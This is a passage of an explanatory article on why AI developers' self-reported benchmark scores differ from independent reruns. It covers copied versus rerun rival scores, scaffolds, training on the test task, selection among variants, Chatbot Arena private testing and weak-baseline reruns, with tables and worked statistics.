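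The small disagreements between columns hardly matter, since one task is worth 0.9 of a point. The test also has too few tasks to rank the top models. A single run at about 74% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the new models from Meta, OpenAI and Google are within 1.7 points of one another. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says that 3.8 Flash "outperforms most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is about one task.

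Fable 5.1's low score is harder to interpret. In OpenAI's table, its 67.4% is 6.3 points below the score of Anthropic's older Opus 5. But Anthropic measured the 67.4% itself, over five runs, and its system card has no DeepSWE score for Opus 5 from the same runs. The gap could reflect a real decline or a difference between Anthropic's setup and Datacurve's. Anthropic also says the benchmark's hidden tests rejected some of Fable 5.1's solutions for being more thorough than the task required, for example because they checked inputs and raised errors. This could lower the model's score under any setup.

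### Why one model has several scores on the same test

Marie also found much larger disagreements. Claude Opus 5 has 75.4% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's and Google's tables but 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows from the software company Zapier, it has 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. The companies' own pages confirm these figures for Anthropic and Meta, and OpenAI's page adds another set:

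| Test and model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 18.1 | 46.7 |

Marie suspected differences in the benchmark's version, scaffold, tools, budgets or scoring. For OSWorld 2.0, the version is at least part of the explanation. Anthropic used the tasks that the benchmark's developers released in August 2026, with the developers' later corrections and its own fixes to the task setup and grading scripts. It had reported its fixes to the developers. Anthropic retested Opus 5 under these conditions and warns that the results are not directly comparable with those from earlier releases.

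OpenAI did not accept the new figure. It used only the tasks that work without internet access, and took the Claude score from the benchmark developers' own runs under the official settings. In a footnote, OpenAI says Anthropic's version has "modified tasks and modified grading". Meta does not state on its product page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, which release produced its 68.3%. It was plausibly an earlier one.

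The source of a competitor's score can change which model appears to win. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the offline tasks, 2.4 points more than Opus 5 on the same tasks. Compared with the 75.4% Anthropic reported for Opus 5, Astra would appear to trail by 2.8 points. OpenAI was right not to make that comparison, because the tasks and the grading differ. But it also left the cell for Fable 5.1 empty, although that model had scored 77.9% on Anthropic's version and OpenAI calls Astra the "world's best computer use model".

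Marie reports that Google, by contrast, copied Anthropic's 75.4% directly. If Google tested Gemini on the official files, the comparison would have been biased against Gemini, because only Opus 5 would have benefited from Anthropic's fixes.

Anthropic's and Meta's AutomationBench scores probably come from different tasks. Anthropic's figures are from the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks so that developers can't train on them. Meta doesn't name its task set, but its scores are about twice as high, which suggests an easier or public set. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol in both tables, so the mismatch matters little to readers who compare models within one table.

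Combining scores from different companies' release tables misleads readers. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 49.6% in Meta's table, and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% in Anthropic's, which makes Meta's model look about 18 points better. But Muse Spark scored slightly below Opus 5 in Meta's table, and Opus 5 scored below Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's.

### Which way does each choice bias the table?

Marie sees nothing improper in copying a published score if the developer names the source and the test conditions match. The danger is uneven treatment. A new model may get a fresh test with the latest scaffold and the highest reasoning effort, while its rivals are represented by older results or ones at lower effort. Each source of scores can bias the table in either direction:

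| Source of the rival's score | Can make the new model look too good if | Can make the rival look too good if |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's own report | The score is old, or from a low effort setting | The rival used corrected tasks, a better scaffold or a more lenient marker |
| A public leaderboard | The leaderboard counts technical failures as wrong answers | The leaderboard's scaffold or limits suit the rival better |
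| The authors' rerun | The authors built the setup around their own model | The authors' setup happens to suit the rival better |
| The higher of two scores | Both scores are too low | One score is high by luck |

The difference between copying and rerunning can be written out. Let $A$ be the new model, tested under its developer's setup $e_A$, and let $B$ be a rival with a published score under its own developer's setup $e_B$. Then

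$$\underbrace{s(A,e_A)-s(B,e_B)}_{\text{lead over copied score}} = \underbrace{s(A,e_A)-s(B,e_A)}_{\text{lead over rerun score}} - \underbrace{\big[s(B,e_B)-s(B,e_A)\big]}_{\text{what B gains from its own setup}}$$

If the rival does better under its own developer's setup, copying shrinks the new model's lead and rerunning enlarges it.

HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to doctors' questions, provides a real case. OpenAI reran the Claude models, while Anthropic had published its own scores. These are the results in per cent, after both companies adjusted for the length of the answers:

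| Claude model | Anthropic's score | OpenAI's rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 63.3 | 60.9 | 2.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | 62.1 | 58.1 | 4.0 |
| Opus 5 | 59.8 | 56.4 | 3.4 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5%. In OpenAI's table, both are ahead of Fable 5.1, which scored 58.1% in the rerun. If OpenAI had instead copied Anthropic's figure of 62.1%, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 would have been 1.3 points rather than 5.3, and Sol would have been behind it.

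The judge model is one likely cause of the difference. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to mark the answers, following what it calls the benchmark's intended procedure, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8. If GPT-5.4 is stricter with all models, OpenAI's rerun is the fairer comparison, and copying Anthropic's published scores would have given the Claude models a few extra points. If GPT-5.4 favors answers in OpenAI's style, the rerun puts Claude at a disadvantage. Readers can't tell which is true from the published scores, but they could if both judges marked the same saved answers from both companies' models.

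A third party's score may not be fair either. Databricks, which made the document test OfficeQA Pro, reported 57.9% for Claude Fable 5 when the model read the documents as images. Anthropic supplied the text instead and got 67.1% for Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. A competitor that gave its own model the text but copied Databricks' figure for Claude could gain about 9 points from the difference in format.

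Technical failures can also be scored differently on a leaderboard than in a developer's own tests. On Toolathlon, a test of using office and web applications, Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were 3.1 and 3.7 points above the leaderboard's. Anthropic traced this to attempts in which the leaderboard's software produced no output (8 of 324 for one model and 11 of 324 for the other), which the leaderboard counts as failures. If a developer ran only its own model and took its rivals' scores from that leaderboard, it could have an advantage of about 3 points.

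On Terminal-Bench 4.0, combining Anthropic's own measurements with leaderboard scores seems to have distorted the comparison little. Anthropic ran its own models and took GPT-5.6 Sol's 37.3% from the leaderboard. It also compared its results for two older models with leaderboard results from the same scaffold. Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Anthropic's runs and 51.8% on the leaderboard, while Fable 5 scored 42.0% and 44.5%. The differences are small and go in opposite directions, so Anthropic's machines gave Claude no obvious advantage. Fable 5.1's lead of 18.5 points over Sol is far larger than either difference, but the scaffolds may account for some of it, since Sol ran in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code.

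Meta's rule of taking the higher score protects rivals from a badly tuned rerun, but it also tends to inflate their scores. If a model's two scores have the same true average and each varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher one will be about 1.1 points too high on average. Because this favors the rivals, a claim that the new model beat them is more convincing.

The same rule makes it harder to compare the rivals with one another. Suppose rival B's self-reported score is 72 and its score in the authors' rerun is 68, while rival C's scores are 69 and 74. The table would show B at 72 and C at 74, a 2-point lead for C. But C leads by 6 points in the authors' rerun, and B leads by 3 in the self-reported scores.

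## What does a developer gain by testing its own model?

On HealthBench Professional, Anthropic's published scores for three Claude models were 2 to 4 points higher than the ones OpenAI measured. A developer may get a higher score than an outsider because it knows how to run the model, because it trained the model for that kind of test, or because it picked the best of several results. These gains differ in whether they would appear again on new questions and whether customers would get them:

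| Source of the higher score | Would it reappear on new questions? | Do customers get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct interface and settings | Yes | Yes, if they use the same ones |
| Training in the test's format | Yes, in that format | Yes, on similar tasks |
| Choosing a variant that is better at the test | Yes | Only if the developer releases that variant |
| Choosing a variant or run that was lucky | No | No |

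### Running the model correctly

Outsiders often reach open models through companies that sell access to them. Epoch AI tested such providers on GPQA-Diamond and found that cut-off answers, lower output limits and lost settings can distort a score. Several providers also rejected requests for GLM-4.6 because they had received too many. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. It normally makes sure that no such errors remain in the scores it publishes, so the experiment shows what can happen to a less careful tester.

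Providers also did noticeably worse at running GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than at running the older Qwen3. They usually fix such bugs over time, but independent testers want to publish soon after a release, when the scores they measure are most likely to be too low.

The developer's own service is a natural reference, but testers who keep their questions secret may avoid it because it often has weaker data protection. They then try other providers and check whether they can reproduce a known score, which is a sensible way to find bugs. But if the known score is the developer's, a later match between the testers' score and the developer's is weaker evidence that the developer was right.

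The format of the requests can also affect scores. The 23-point gap on tau-bench that Epoch AI mentions comes from a post by MiniMax (2025) about its model M2, which reasons between tool calls. Each time an agent's software calls the model, it sends the conversation so far. The standard format, OpenAI's Chat Completions, had no place for the model's earlier reasoning, so the software left it out.

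Suppose M2 is working for an airline and concludes from the rules that a customer may change a ticket but not cancel it. If the next request omits that reasoning, M2 has to work through the rules again and may get them wrong. These are four of the five results that MiniMax published:

| Test | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau², a later version of tau-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
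| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

MiniMax gave no margins of error and was recommending its own interface at the time. But M2 scored higher on all five tests when its reasoning was sent back to it, and the explanation is plausible. An outsider can get the same benefit, because MiniMax added a field to its OpenAI-style interface for sending the reasoning back. The lower scores are still relevant to customers whose software drops the reasoning. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports a smaller effect for its own models, with gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses interface.

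### Training for the test

A developer usually knows during training which benchmarks it will report. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call any use of that knowledge in training "training on the test task". For example, a developer may add multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the data that produces the best benchmark scores. This differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data. The three researchers consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and propose giving every model the same preparation before comparing them.

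They tested 56 open base models, which had no later training as chat assistants, on MMLU and GSM8K. They wanted to know whether models trained after November 2023 were better than older ones that had used the same amount of computation in training. To find out, they fitted this equation, leaving aside random error:

$$A = r + \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N$$

$A$ is the model's accuracy, $r$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, and $C$ is the training computation. $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and $\alpha$ is how quickly accuracy rises after that. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. That advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

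They then trained every model on the same examples. For MMLU, these were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage fell to 0.5 points on each test. Models with more training computation still scored higher, so the extra training had not made all the models equal.

The researchers also produced the gap deliberately. They gave older models the task training, and these models led copies without it by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Training both groups further on the same data removed the lead.

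Memorizing questions probably doesn't explain the newer models' advantage. On two other tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models led by about 1 point or less when the software compared the probabilities of the answer texts. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the lead was 11 to 12 points. Memorizing the questions should have helped in both formats.

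Giving every model the same task training can change which developer seems to have better models. At equal computation, Qwen 1.5 outperformed Llama 2 before this training, while the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterward, all three families performed about equally well.

Newer models may still be better than older ones, because the comparison is at equal training computation and many newer models use more. A buyer may also care about the skill that the adjustment removes, for example if they have many multiple-choice questions to answer. The method's biggest practical limit is that it requires training each model further, which outsiders can rarely do on equal terms with closed models.

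Smaller details of format can also affect scores. Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, describes open models losing points because testers used answer formats that did not match the models' training. Meta's models, for example, used a very specific format for the mathematics test MATH. A model's developer knows such formats, while an outsider has to find them in the documentation or by trial and error.

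In agent tests, a model has an equivalent advantage if it was trained with the tools that the test provides. Epoch AI's scaffold for SWE-bench Verified has editing tools in Anthropic's and OpenAI's styles. In February 2026, Epoch AI added newer versions of OpenAI's tools for models released after GPT-5.1. A model trained with a different style of editing tool may be at a disadvantage there, although many developers have adopted one of those two styles.

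### Choosing the best of several variants

Near the end of development, a company often has several versions of a model, and it may try each with several prompts. Choosing the highest score makes the result look better than it is, even if every version is equally good. If each score has a standard error of $\sigma$ and the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of $N$ scores will on average be $c_N\sigma$ points too high, where $c_N$ depends only on $N$:

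| Variants tested | $c_N$ | Average excess if the standard error is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

Real variants differ, so some of the gain from choosing will be real. Let $\sigma_q$ be the standard deviation of the variants' true levels and $\sigma_e$ the standard error of each score. Compared with the average variant, the chosen one appears better by

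$$c_N\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2} = \underbrace{\frac{c_N\,\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}}_{\text{real gain}} + \underbrace{\frac{c_N\,\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}}_{\text{luck}}$$

A developer might test ten variants of its model and choose the one with the highest score. If the variants' true scores and the test's random error each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the chosen variant can be expected to score about 4.4 points above the average variant, and half of that lead is luck. Retesting it on new questions would estimate its real gain without the luck of selection.

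### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over this kind of selection is about Chatbot Arena, whose scores come from a statistical model of users' votes. A language model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena without having to publish all the scores. They counted 27 such variants from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

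"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports its own experiment with private testing on Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a developer who could keep only the higher score would still gain several places.

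In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for only ten variants. Arena, the site's operator, replied that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports Arena's figure if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes between well-matched models, the standard error is about 6 points on Arena's scale, so the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. The simulated 50-point gain from 20 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes each, luck would cause little of that spread, so the gain would come mostly from real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

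Arena and Singh and colleagues disagree about whether that kind of gain is a problem. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model benefits everyone. Singh and colleagues object that a developer with one entry can lose to a slightly weaker rival that chose its entry from twenty variants. Customers do gain if the preferred variant is the one released, but the ranking no longer shows which developer has the better models on average.

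Arena adds that the part of a score due to luck soon disappears as new votes arrive. How soon depends on how many old votes still count toward the score. If an 11-point excess comes from 3,000 votes and all of them still count, 3,000 new votes would halve it and about 30,000 would reduce it to 1 point.

Access was also in dispute. Arena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit variants, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. An open policy can still favor large companies if smaller ones don't know about it or have fewer variants to test.

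Private testing also gives developers the questions that users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Training on this data is a form of training on the test task. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed questions and a judge model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

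Arena has since changed some of its rules. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* keeps the score of a model tested before release "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This removes much of the luck from the score. But developers may still test several variants and withdraw them, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently. Arena also still shares conversations with developers.

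### The Llama 4 variant

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard that differed from the one it released. Skila AI, a news site, reports that this "experimental" version ranked second with 1417 points, while the public version ranked 32nd. A 30-place gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the entry for human preference.

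It is acceptable to customize a model for Arena's voters, and a company could sell the result as a chat product. The problem with Llama 4 was that people who downloaded it got a different model from the one that had earned the rank. Arena now requires developers that submit a model shortly before its release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical.

The practice may have extended beyond one leaderboard. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. If so, no single model had all the scores in the table, and a customer who chose Llama 4 for two of its strengths might not have found both in the same model.

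### Other choices that favor the developer

Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, catalogued 44 practices that can make results misleading. They use "hacking" for choosing settings after seeing which ones help, and "nerfing" for weakening the models used for comparison. These are some of the forms that a developer's own tests can take:

| Practice | What the developer does | Could it be accidental? |
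|---|---|---|
| Runtime hacking | Chooses sampling settings after seeing the scores | No |
| Runtime nerfing | Puts less work into rivals' sampling settings | Plausibly |
| Prompt hacking | Reports whichever prompt scored best | Plausibly |
| Harness hacking | Chooses the evaluation code that favors its model | No |
| Subset hacking | Tries parts of a benchmark until its model wins | No |
| Golden seed | Trains with many random seeds and keeps the best | No |

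The third column gives the catalogue's own classification. "No" seems too strong for some rows, since a developer could change evaluation libraries for good reasons and keep the one with the higher score without much thought. Leech and colleagues don't say how common the practices are.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it treated the models it compared unequally and partly disclosed this. Chan points out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that OpenAI compared GPT-4o's MMLU score with step-by-step reasoning, 88.7%, to rivals' scores without it. Tested the same way as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, so its lead over Claude 3 Opus, at 86.8%, was 0.4 points rather than 1.9. OpenAI mentioned the reasoning in a caption but did not make clear that the other models had not used it.

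Omitting some of a benchmark's tasks can look like subset hacking even when the cause is innocent. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini, citing infrastructure problems. If a model passes 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could range from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on the other 23.

The real effect is probably much smaller. Anthropic left out 11 tasks when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers. Epoch AI calculated that excluding its 16 would change GPT-5 mini's public leaderboard score from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI may have left out different tasks, but there is no obvious reason why tasks that fail to run because of technical problems should be much harder than the rest.

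### How well do self-reported scores hold up?

On GPQA-Diamond, developers' own scores agree well with independent ones. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its published score with Epoch AI's own. Seven of the published scores came from the developers:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
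| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |

The eighth score, for Mistral Large, came from a third party and was 2.7 points below Epoch AI's. None of the eight differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI found no sign that developers had used majority voting to raise their scores.

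The comparison is better at ruling out large exaggerations than small ones. By Epoch AI's test, a developer's score would have to be about 4 to 6 points too high for the difference to be statistically significant. Six of the seven developers' scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. This could be chance, but a small advantage from better settings or selection could also explain it.

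Larger gaps are likely on agent tests, because the scaffold, tools, time limits and handling of earlier reasoning each give the developer another chance to do better than an outsider. Results from February 2026 support this. The SWE-bench team ran current models on SWE-bench Verified in its own simple scaffold, with the same system prompt for all. The table compares its results, as reported by Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, with the headline scores listed by AI Tech Connect, which appear to be the developers' own:

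| Model | Headline score | SWE-bench team's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 76.8 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 75.6 | 5.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | 75.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 72.8 | 7.2 |
| GLM-5 | 77.8 | 72.8 | 5.0 |

All five headline scores are higher than those in the team's run, by 5.2 points on average, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Claude Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2 by 0.9 points in the headline scores and by 4.0 in the team's run. A model that had seen the answers in training would have that advantage in both tests, so contamination is also unlikely to explain the gap, although OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated".

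Epoch AI's results from the same month show a similar gap. According to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 68%, compared with the 76.3% OpenAI had reported, and GPT-5.2 scored 74%. The two independent scores for GPT-5.2 are therefore closer to each other than to the headline score. The blog attributes the GPT-5.1 gap to the scaffold, which is plausible, though reasoning effort and token limits may also have differed.

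Such gaps don't show that developers invented or cherry-picked their scores, because a model will often score lower with a simple common scaffold than with one its developer has refined. When the scaffold is the same, the gap can be small, as it was for Anthropic's runs of Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Independent checks are still too rare to establish how large the gap usually is. Türkoğlu found a third-party evaluation in only eight of the 40 technical reports in the audit. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party.

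Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups of results from several organizations. They made no allowance for random error and don't report how often the developer's score was higher. They also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for disagreement across all combinations that several parties had reported, so the frequency depends heavily on how one groups the results.

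When a developer and an outsider report different results, the reason is often impossible to find. For 180 combinations reported by both, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as temperature and output limit, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reports that Epoch AI's own test, published on April 18, 2025, found a score of about 10%.

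Greater use of computation probably explains part of the difference. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI's chief research officer had attributed the higher score to "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's published results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, so the company had not hidden the weaker result, although the 25% became the headline.

Epoch AI offered two other explanations, quoted by BusinessGhana. OpenAI may have used a stronger internal scaffold, and it may have tested o3 on an version with 180 problems, while Epoch AI's had 290. The different problems probably don't explain the whole gap. If o3 solved 25% of 180 problems, it solved 45. If all 180 were also in the larger set, those 45 would give a score of 15.5% even if o3 failed every new problem.

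The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model "tuned for chat/product use" and that all the released versions used less computation than the one it had tested.

A smaller model can't fully explain the gap, because a similar one appeared for o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported o3-mini solving over 32% of the problems at high effort with a Python tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that the higher scores could have come from some combination of computation, tools, scaffolding and majority voting. He was "pretty sure" that the public had no way to get that performance from the model.

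OpenAI also had unusual access to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50. A developer with the answers can try many scaffolds and keep the one that scores best, even if it never trains on the problems. The other explanations don't require OpenAI to have chosen a scaffold this way or trained on the problems, and we can't tell from the published scores how much each explanation contributed.

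Neither score is comparable with current FrontierMath results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version, released in June 2026, dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The page also gives the exact prompt and a limit of one million tokens per problem, so a developer that gets a different score can check whether those settings caused the difference.

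## What happens when weak baselines are run again?

A paper on a new training method usually reports a gain, which is the new model's score minus the baseline's. A badly run baseline makes that gain look larger. When other researchers have rerun such baselines more carefully, many gains have shrunk and some have disappeared, but a few have held up.

### Older cases

In 2017 the usual baseline for language modeling was the LSTM, a neural network design from 1997. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared it with the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by automated search. Both were newer and had better published results. In the comparison, all three designs had the same number of parameters, and the same automatic tuner chose their hyperparameters.

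They measured perplexity, which is lower for better models:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 60 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 60 equally likely ones. These are the results on the Penn Treebank, a standard set of texts, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters:

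| Design | Best earlier result | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first because tuning helped it far more than the others. Melis and colleagues think the highway network's developers had already tuned their own design more thoroughly, and call this "nearly unavoidable during model development". They could not rule out that their setup happened to favor LSTMs. On a third dataset, the LSTM only tied with the highway network. Equal tuning also took a lot of computation, with about 1,500 trials for one LSTM.

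In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) used one codebase to rebuild dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They first checked that their unmodified Transformer scored about as well as published models of similar size, so that a weak baseline would not make the changes look better than they were. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mostly changes that were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase they were using.

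Their experiment had the opposite weakness to the papers it tested. They kept the hyperparameters fixed, so a change that needed different ones could look worse than it was. They made an exception for two changes that did much better with another optimizer, the algorithm that updates the model during training.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeats the exercise with 20 newer changes and larger models. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two changes passed a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of those two broke down in all three runs.

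### Retesting the reasoning methods of 2025

After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, many small teams published methods for improving open models' mathematical ability. Most used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Others used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In these papers, a larger model usually wrote the solutions.

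Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose measurements of seeds and temperatures came up earlier, retested these models in lighteval on the same type of rented graphics processor, using each model's own chat template and the sampling settings that suited it best. They averaged ten runs on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, and three runs on the larger mathematics and science sets MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

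One group of RL methods started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | AIME 2024 gain divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (start) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 | – |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 | 0.1 |
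| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 | 0.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 1.4 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 | 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 | 3.2 |

The last column follows from the other figures. DeepScaleR's gain is 8.3 points, and since each score is an average of ten runs, the gain has a standard error of $\sqrt{(4.8^2+6.6^2)/10}$, or 2.6 points. This error reflects only random variation between runs on these 30 problems.

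The reported gains of 10 to 15 points for the three Open-RS models on several tests almost disappeared in the rerun. L1-Exact and L1-Max also failed to beat the starting model on AIME 2024, but their developers had trained them mainly to write shorter answers. Light-R1, a larger model, scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 52.3% for its starting model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR brought robust improvements. That seems too harsh on FastCuRL, which matched or beat DeepScaleR on AMC 2023, MATH500 and OlympiadBench and trailed it by less than a point on AIME 2024. The main evidence for separating them is AIME 2025, where the gap was 3.3 points, equal to one exam question. The paper's opening figure also overstates the new models' failure to improve, because it compares their averages with the range of the starting model's individual runs, which vary more than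 averages do.

### Which gains survived?

RL helped much more when it started from a base model. These are the results for methods that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (start) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 | 29.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 | 39.3 |
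| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 | 41.3 |

The gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH500 are too large to be noise. On AIME, LIMR gained 10.0 points on the 2024 problems but lost 0.9 on the 2025 ones, and Oat-Zero gained 7.3 points in 2024 and 0.1 in 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the 2024 problems. The 2025 problems may also be too hard for these models, since the starting model solved fewer than three of the 30.

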